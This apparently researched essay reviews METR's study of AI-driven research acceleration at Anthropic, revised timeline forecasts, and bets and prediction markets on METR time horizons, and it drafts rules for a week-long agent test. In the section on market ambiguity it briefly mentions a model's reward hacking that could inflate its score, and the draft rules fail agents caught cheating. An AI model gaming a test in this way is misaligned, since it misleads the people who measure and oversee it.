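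A faster rise doesn't show that AI caused the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, sets out the evidence that METR could publish. The speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. Early in 2026, Claude was doing almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it was doing about a quarter, under supervision. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but would not explain why it lasted.

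Staff also said in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little thought. Even if employees did work 12 times as fast, the company would speed up by less, because they would still have to wait for experiments and for one another.

METR wrote about 100 pages after some 15 interviews and a long review of Anthropic's data on training, code and spending. Most of this evidence is secret, so readers mostly have to trust METR's account of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it made redactions to keep other developers from learning how to develop AI faster. METR's own staff disagreed about parts of the evidence.

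Ord gave the strongest reason to think the speed-up is smaller. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a single jump. Ord calculated that if this jump is counted separately, the index rose only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had removed, leaving only the index. METR does say that the removed evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris may be right, but outsiders can't check. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested the result against public data, hoping to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced.

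METR also noted that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Its speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models, perhaps because the company was catching up.

In August Anthropic had told the public that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger precautions. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but had no part in the study, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had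 crossed the threshold. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing first said that it might do so imminently, and Rodriguez reports that a later version said it had. Because the threshold is so hard to measure, the company and its reviewers could disagree for months about whether Anthropic has crossed it.

### The November revisions

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. (If the causes multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) That put Anthropic five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, such a speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance.

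All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

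One of their methods is Bayes' rule by simulation. They ran their model many times and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In those runs, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. But a model that gave under 4% to something that then happened is probably wrong, and the few runs that got it right may have done so for bad reasons. They recognize this and looked for what went wrong, but reached no firm answer. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave the second half of 2027, and one based on what staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028.

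Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi. He said he had been seriously wrong and that the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Shlegeris now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, brought his forecast forward in October. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he now expects AI to be able to improve itself fully in 2027 rather than 2028. He cited recent results in mathematics and a new test of research judgment, on which AI's score had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The best model beat a baseline set by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of their cost. The result bears on Greenblatt's main reason for caution, that judgment improves slowly. But the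 test has only eight tasks, and it covers designing experiments and interpreting their results, not choosing which problem to work on.

Zvi, by contrast, made only small changes to his forecast because, like the forecaster who was 95% sure of the crossing, he had expected something like METR's result. He thought people who were making large changes should have made them months before. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and both it and OpenAI had been saying that AI was accelerating their work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

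Ord's calculation would also justify a smaller change. If the true speed-up is 1.4 and AI again accounts for 80% of it, AI has made progress about 1.3 times as fast. That is at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected, so he would have had little to revise.

Naam thinks the forecasters are moving in the wrong direction. OpenAI and Google have now released data on how their agents do at real work, and he argues that people should rely on it instead of benchmarks and models built on them. His evidence is strong against anyone who takes METR's hours as a description of an agent's working day, but weaker against METR's November finding. AI can speed up research a good deal even while people still define the jobs and correct the results.

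### Whether task length still matters

Measuring AI research directly gives better evidence about when AI will transform it than a benchmark of software tasks does. A forecaster who starts from task length has to guess how METR's tasks compare with real ones, how much of research is coding, and how much the rest of research speeds up when coding does. METR's study of Anthropic doesn't require those guesses. Forecasters have accordingly come to rely less on task length. Of the methods in the AI Futures Project's November update, only the full model still uses time horizons, as one of three ways to estimate what an Automated Coder requires.

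But the two kinds of evidence overlap more than they seem to. Anthropic's index also comes from benchmarks, and it too fails to capture messy work. The doubling time of METR's horizons has also fallen by about half, from seven months to 3.6. A forecaster who multiplies the odds once for the faster index and again for the faster horizons would therefore count some of the same evidence twice. The Anthropic study mainly adds the judgment that AI is the cause of the speedup.

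Task length is also more practical because METR can measure it for any company's public model and outsiders can rerun the analysis. The Anthropic study covers one developer and required months of cooperation from that company, which could delete anything it chose.

The most alarming forecasts depend on the speed-up growing over time. Rodriguez describes how two years of progress in one year could become two years in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. The periods after the first year add up to less than a year no matter how many there are, which is how Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation has the same shape as the curve titotal criticized, and a single measurement of today's pace can't show whether the speed-up is growing.

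If AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November, the extra speed rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. If Ord is right and the November figure was about 1.3, the extra speed doubled in nine or ten months. At these rates, AI would be making progress about 3.5 times as fast by May 2027 on the faster path and about 1.5 times as fast on the slower one. A repeat of METR's study in the spring could distinguish between the two, even with intervals as wide as the present ones.

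## Bets and prediction markets on task length

People who disagree about a forecast can bet on it. They need resolution criteria, the written rules that decide who wins, and writing these makes both sides state exactly what they expect to see. METR's time horizons have an advantage for such bets because they come from an outside organization and neither bettor controls them. But the estimates have wide error bars, METR sometimes revises them, and in 2026 they reached the limit of what METR could measure.

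### The bet between Wyeth and Kokotajlo

In 2025 Wyeth was betting on Manifold against METR's trend. Manifold is a site where people use play money, called mana, to trade shares in the answers to questions. A share pays one mana if its answer proves right, so a price of 0.57 means a 57% chance. These markets work badly when few people trade, and in *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* Wyeth asked readers for liquidity, money for others to trade against.

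Wyeth also offered the "AI 2027" team a cash bet, and Kokotajlo later made one, with METR's published horizon as the measure. A Manifold market on the bet favoured Kokotajlo. Wyeth thought shares in a Wyeth win were cheap, but held off buying any to see where the price would end up.

Some people who agreed with Wyeth about AI would have taken Kokotajlo's side of the bet. One commenter was about 80% sure that language models were not on the way to AGI, but still expected an eight-hour horizon by 2027 and perhaps by early 2026, which is when it happened. The commenter thought models would keep improving in the same areas without becoming generally intelligent. The bet therefore couldn't settle the larger dispute for everyone in it.

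By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown a longer horizon than Wyeth expected. Wyeth wrote that the bet might be lost and that straight trend lines like METR's seemed increasingly trustworthy. After METR scored Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Wyeth announced that Kokotajlo had won easily, though both had hoped Kokotajlo would lose. Kokotajlo asked Wyeth to give the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, and to send him a picture of the receipt.

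Neither bettor named the stake or the exact threshold when they settled. They also didn't dispute the measurement, although METR's interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so the loser could have demanded a second model or a better test. Dozens of strangers trading on a market can't rely on that much goodwill, so they need more precise settlement rules.

### What the markets paid for

Josh You's Manifold market, *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, was to resolve based on the longest 50% horizon that METR had reported by 30 April 2026 for any model released by 28 February. The two-month gap gave METR time to test late releases. The table shows the prices at two points.

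| Horizon | Before METR scored Opus 4.6 | Early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | 1% | 0.2% |
| 4 to 6 hours | 25% | 0.2% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 57% | 0.1% |
| 8 to 16 hours | 13% | 92% |
| 16 hours or more | 4% | 7% |

Traders had given about a one in eight chance to the range that includes Opus 4.6's result of 12 hours. They had mostly extended the recent trend, and one called 6 to 8 hours the obvious bet.

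The rules were good because they specified which answer an exact boundary belonged to and used METR's reported figure, regardless of its interval. The second rule mattered because the first interval for Opus 4.6 went up to 98 hours. Some traders were still paying 25% for "16 hours or more" after METR had published its estimate of 14.5 hours, and an automated trader bought the 8-to-16-hour answer because only the reported figure counted.

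Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* covered the whole year and offered 18 thresholds, from 6 to 50 hours. Around the start of February, before the Opus 4.6 result, traders gave a 71% chance that the best horizon would pass 16 hours and a 23% chance that it would pass 32. A trader posted a rough poll of METR staff, who gave 68% and 29%. Twelve people answered the first question and ten the second, and about half were technical researchers. The staff and the traders agreed closely, but traders could read the poll, so the agreement is a weak cross-check.

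The best horizon seems to have passed both thresholds, including the one METR's staff had thought unlikely. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May, and agents were reportedly finishing about a week's work by November. The staff had given that threshold a 29% chance, so they weren't badly wrong, but even with an inside view of the measurements they did no better than someone who expected something close to the trend.

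The staff also gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer. Their 29% estimate was made on the assumption that METR would still be reporting something like its current measure. If a market returns everyone's money when the result is unclear, 29% is a fair price for "more than 32 hours". If an unclear result counts as "no", the fair price is 0.6 × 0.29, or about 17%. The market's few lines of rules didn't specify which applied.

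### When the number is in doubt

METR doesn't score every model. In a market that counts only published scores, a bet on fast progress can lose even if AI improves quickly enough, if METR doesn't have time to measure the improvement.

A market can pay the wrong people if a score is later corrected. The market on the best horizon of 2026 allowed its creator to pay out on any threshold as soon as a model passed it. Before METR cut its first score for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12, the rules allowed a payout on "more than 14 hours". That payout would have turned out to be right, because Mythos passed 14 hours in May, but in a market with a March deadline it would have been wrong. The LessWrong user tdko noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the same correction lowered some recent 50% horizons by 10 to 20% but slightly raised the 80% horizons. A market on a model's 50% horizon and one on its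 80% horizon could therefore have moved in opposite directions.

The thresholds were also much closer together than METR's measurements justified. Four were 19, 20, 21 and 22 hours. METR says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest, though, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Twelve of the 18 thresholds were above 16 hours, and METR said its measurements in that range were unreliable until it had longer tasks.

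Several of these problems came together in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, which was to pay out on METR's "headline" result for any model released by the end of August. By the end of June, traders could make a case for four of its six answers:

- 8 to 12 hours, if an early version of a preview such as Mythos did not count as released. The best score would then be Opus 4.6's, which was just under 12 hours.
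- 12 to 16 hours, if Mythos counted and its horizon was just under 16 hours.
- 16 to 24 hours, if Mythos counted and its horizon was 16 hours or slightly more.
- 24 hours or more, if GPT-5.6 Sol's reward hacking counted as success.

The word "headline" probably rules out the last of these, because METR usually counts cheating as failure. Under the market's rules, traders might get their money back if METR changed its tasks and the new results were too hard to compare with the old ones. One trader thought a 40% chance of an ambiguous result was "pretty bad".

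Betting on the doubling time avoids relying on a single model's score. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* resolves by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon for every model that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record. If the line rises by s per day, the doubling time is ln 2 / s days. The market can still resolve if METR stops publishing. One trader calculated that, if Opus 4.6 had been METR's last score, the market would have resolved to 3.7 months, based on the previous year's record-setters.

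Changing the tasks can still change which traders win. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's old tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on the new ones. If a model had a 40-hour horizon a year later, the doubling time calculated from these two points alone would be 3.9 months using the old figure and 4.1 months using the new one. The market has separate answers for 3.5 to 4 months and 4 to 4.5 months, so a trader could lose because METR had revised the score of a model that was already out. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months doesn't settle this market, because METR used a different set of models and tasks.

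The same market bars agents from any large advantage over the people METR timed. For example, an agent can't submit several answers and keep the best, or use more computing power than a person's wages for the task would buy. These conditions are sensible, but METR's time horizon doesn't by itself show whether a model met them, so the rules make Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project the judge. He knows the subject well, though he also publishes forecasts that depend on the doubling time.

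Some markets open with unclear resolution criteria. In a Manifold market on whether the six-month doubling would continue, traders asked the creator whether the question concerned the 50% or the 80% horizon and how to calculate the answer. The creator replied that it would resolve "yes" if, for four months in a row, no model had doubled the record from six months earlier. Another trader then asked whether that had already happened.

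Unreleased models are harder to deal with, and most of these markets would have ignored the ones in METR's study of Anthropic. A LessWrong commenter described an extreme case for a bet that depends on a public forecasting site. A superintelligence could exist in 2027, work quietly for years and get public recognition only in 2030, after the sceptics had collected their winnings. The site might also close or reword its question. The commenter argued that the person with short timelines loses if any one of several things goes wrong.

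Careful rules can prevent many disputes over who won a bet. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that US output per person, after inflation, would grow by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), growth counts only if it takes output above its previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. If a figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate. Later revisions don't reopen a settled bet, and a neutral arbiter decides if the government abandons the series. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD*, the two sides of a smaller bet on unemployment discussed similar terms, including a suggestion to choose an arbiter or call off the bet if the data stopped.

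People betting on task length could copy all of these clauses except the one for close calls. A narrow band around the threshold works for economic output because the revisions are usually small. But the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the bottom, so a band wide enough to cover the uncertainty would leave almost every result undecided.

### Bets on lists of feats

A bet can instead list things that AI must do. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Judged on the money alone, the bet is worth it for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of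 winning.

Six of the tasks are ones that an ordinary adult or an expert can do, such as following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. The other four are at the limit of what people can do: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making discoveries worthy of a Nobel, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Brundage needs AI to do at least two of these four, even if it does all the others.

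One task, which is close to the test that Wyeth's reader proposed, requires AI to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert user. Large programs written by people nearly always contain bugs, so a judge who takes "bug-free" literally could fail almost any program this long. The bet's panel has broad discretion to decide how strictly to read the term. It can also count a task that no AI has attempted if the task looks feasible for about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work.

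At the end of 2025, *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps do the reading task but fell short of four of the ten, as Marcus had predicted for that year. AI has improved greatly in the year since, most of all in mathematics. It is now much more likely to manage the proof-checking task, though Brundage would still need it to do one of the other three.

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu set a much lower bar in 2022. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed benchmark scores, a very large training run, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that can wash and put away dishes, and a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake in 100,000 miles. They offered even odds that no more than one of these would happen by the start of 2026.

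Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet on longer AI timelines. Barnett conceded in 2023, and by February 2025 traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave the pair an 8% chance of winning. Models reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in summer 2025, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

The number of feats a bet requires matters as much as the feats themselves. Any two were enough to beat Barnett and Besiroglu, so the two easiest decided the bet, and robots' failure to handle dishes without breaking them did not help the pair. Brundage needs eight out of ten, so his bet depends on the harder feats. Someone could have won against Barnett in 2026 and still lose on Brundage's side in 2027 while holding the same views.

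Predictions about concrete feats can be as hard to judge as those about time horizons. *Hurtling through 2026* scores one forecaster's own predictions for the year, with help from two AI models, Sol and Fable. One prediction involved AI making a video game from a single paragraph of instructions. Both models rated it as probably true, citing games on sale that their makers advertised as almost entirely the work of AI. The forecaster suspected that people had given the AI far more guidance than one paragraph. Settling the question would require knowing how the games were made.

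### Paying the pessimist first

Wyeth could pay Kokotajlo the ordinary way because day-long software tasks arrived well before any upheaval. This is an advantage of betting on an early sign. Someone who bets that AI will cause human extinction can never collect, and the winner of a bet on explosive growth may collect when they are already rich or money matters less.

The growth bet shows how this distorts the odds. MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000, which makes the bet fair at a 20% chance of explosive growth. But if a dollar would be worth half as much to them after such growth, they need a 33% chance to break even. The bet adjusts payments for inflation, but that doesn't solve the problem. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, and whether that money would still be useful depends on how the growth came about.

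A bet can also be set up so that the sceptic pays at the start and the pessimist pays back more if the predicted event doesn't happen. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. If AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. If Caplan is right, he has in effect made a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation.

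Greenblatt once offered a larger bet of this kind to a sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum. The sceptic would send him $50,000 straight away. If AI couldn't automate the job of a typical senior software engineer by 2031, Greenblatt would send back $75,000. He arrived at roughly this figure by multiplying three numbers:

$50,000 × (1 + 1/5) × 1.045^5.5

The 1/5 sets the odds, and the last term adds interest at 4.5% a year for five and a half years. In today's money, Greenblatt gains $50,000 if he is right and loses $10,000 if he is wrong, so he breaks even if his chance of being right is 10/60, or about 17%. He also has the money to spend in the meantime.

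For the sceptic, the interest rate matters as much as the odds. Getting $75,000 back for $50,000 is a return of about 7.6% a year. The sceptic expected stocks to grow by around 10% a year, which would turn $50,000 into about $84,000 over the same period, so they could be right about AI and still end up about $9,000 worse off than if they had never bet. Keeping Greenblatt's odds but charging 10% interest would raise the repayment to about $101,000.

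They didn't make the bet, partly because $50,000 was a large share of the sceptic's savings. The sceptic also agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031, and doubted only that explosive growth would follow. Greenblatt had chosen a milestone that would arrive early enough for people to act on it. An early milestone makes payment easier, but the two sides are more likely to agree about whether it will be reached.

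Another objection to bets on extinction is that a pessimist could take out an ordinary loan instead, which also wouldn't have to be repaid if the world ended. Commenters raised this under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, a bet in which the pessimist got the money first. The reply was that the only loans available required cryptocurrency as collateral and charged about 10% interest a year, which might rise above 15%.

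Guaranteeing payment is also a problem for these bets. The sceptic has to trust that the pessimist, who expects to be dead by then, will keep enough money to pay up years later. If the sceptic asks for a deposit, the pessimist may have to lock up twice as much as they receive. A commenter pointed out that a pessimist who wanted to fund a campaign group would therefore do better to give it their own money. The people in the growth bet set no money aside and rely on their reputations.

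### Draft rules for the one-week test

The other test from the 2025 discussion requires an agent to often complete messy, week-long software tasks and ask about whatever is unclear. No published score settles this test, so bettors would have to run it themselves. These rules are based on the markets and bets above.

1. A neutral organizer collects 20 jobs that software teams really want done, with no more than two from any team and no public code. The organizer fixes the list before choosing the AI.
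2. Two skilled engineers who are new to the project do each job. If both fail, the organizer drops it. If the median time for the remaining jobs is under 35 hours, or fewer than 15 jobs remain, the bet is off.
3. The team describes the job in a page or less, as it would for a colleague. At least half of these requests leave out something that matters.
4. The person who wrote the request answers written questions for up to two hours per attempt, without knowing whether a person or an agent is asking. They can explain what they want but not how to build it.
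5. The agent uses a model that the public can buy on the deadline. It gets one attempt at each job and can spend no more than the engineers' average pay for it.
6. Three engineers with no connection to either bettor judge all the work without knowing who did it. A job succeeds if at least two of them would accept the result after no more than two hours of corrections. If the logs show that the agent cheated, the job fails.
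7. The agent passes if it succeeds at 70% of the jobs, which is 14 if all 20 remain. An arbiter whom both sides have named beforehand settles disputes, and later discoveries don't reopen the bet.

The 70% mark defines "often" as at least 14 successes in 20 jobs. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would pass by luck about 6% of the time, while one with a true rate of 80% would pass about 91% of the time. In 2023, a LessWrong user looking for a bet suggested an 80% mark, because a low mark lets an unreliable AI pass by a fluke and a very high one may demand more than people can do. That is a reasonable alternative, but with 20 jobs, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 80% would fail more than a third of the time.

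One attempt at each of 20 jobs is better than four attempts at each of five, because an agent that fails a task once will usually fail it again. The judges may sometimes recognize an agent's style, and the rules can't prevent that. The rules also exclude unreleased models, so a pass could come months after a company has privately seen the same result.

The table gives a rough budget, assuming that everyone involved earns $100 an hour.

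| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing 20 jobs, at 10 hours each | 200 | $20,000 |
| Two engineers on each job, at 40 hours each | 1,600 | $160,000 |
| Answering questions, at 2 hours for each of 60 attempts | 120 | $12,000 |
| Three judges, at 3 hours each for 60 pieces of work | 540 | $54,000 |
| Recruiting people and checking for cheating | 200 | $20,000 |
| Running the agent | | $5,000 to $80,000 |
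| Total | 2,660 | $271,000 to $346,000 |

The agent is probably the cheapest part. Clark (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251 to run on a MirrorCode task that would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Twenty runs at that price would cost about $5,000. Vague jobs may take more attempts, so the upper figure assumes that running the agent costs as much as an engineer would earn.

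Preparing the jobs could cost more than the table allows. Someone who had made a roughly 20-hour task for METR said it took less than 20 hours to create, but most of the effort went into putting it in METR's format and finding and managing a person to test it. Using real jobs avoids the work of inventing a task, but they still have to be formatted and tested.

Testing a second model on the same jobs would cost only about $27,000 for questions, judging and computing, and checking for cheating would take additional time. The jobs would have to stay secret between the two tests.

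The full cost is about the same as the $300,000 at stake in the growth bet, and most bets on AI are far smaller. The biggest saving would come from having the team's own engineers do jobs they would have done anyway. That removes the $160,000 but makes the test much harder. If newcomers take at least five times as long as insiders, as in METR's small comparison, a job that takes an insider 40 hours is at least a 200-hour job on METR's scale. Bettors could instead halve the number of jobs to ten and require at least seven successes. That would cost about half as much, but an agent with only a 50% chance of success on each job would pass the test about 17% of the time.
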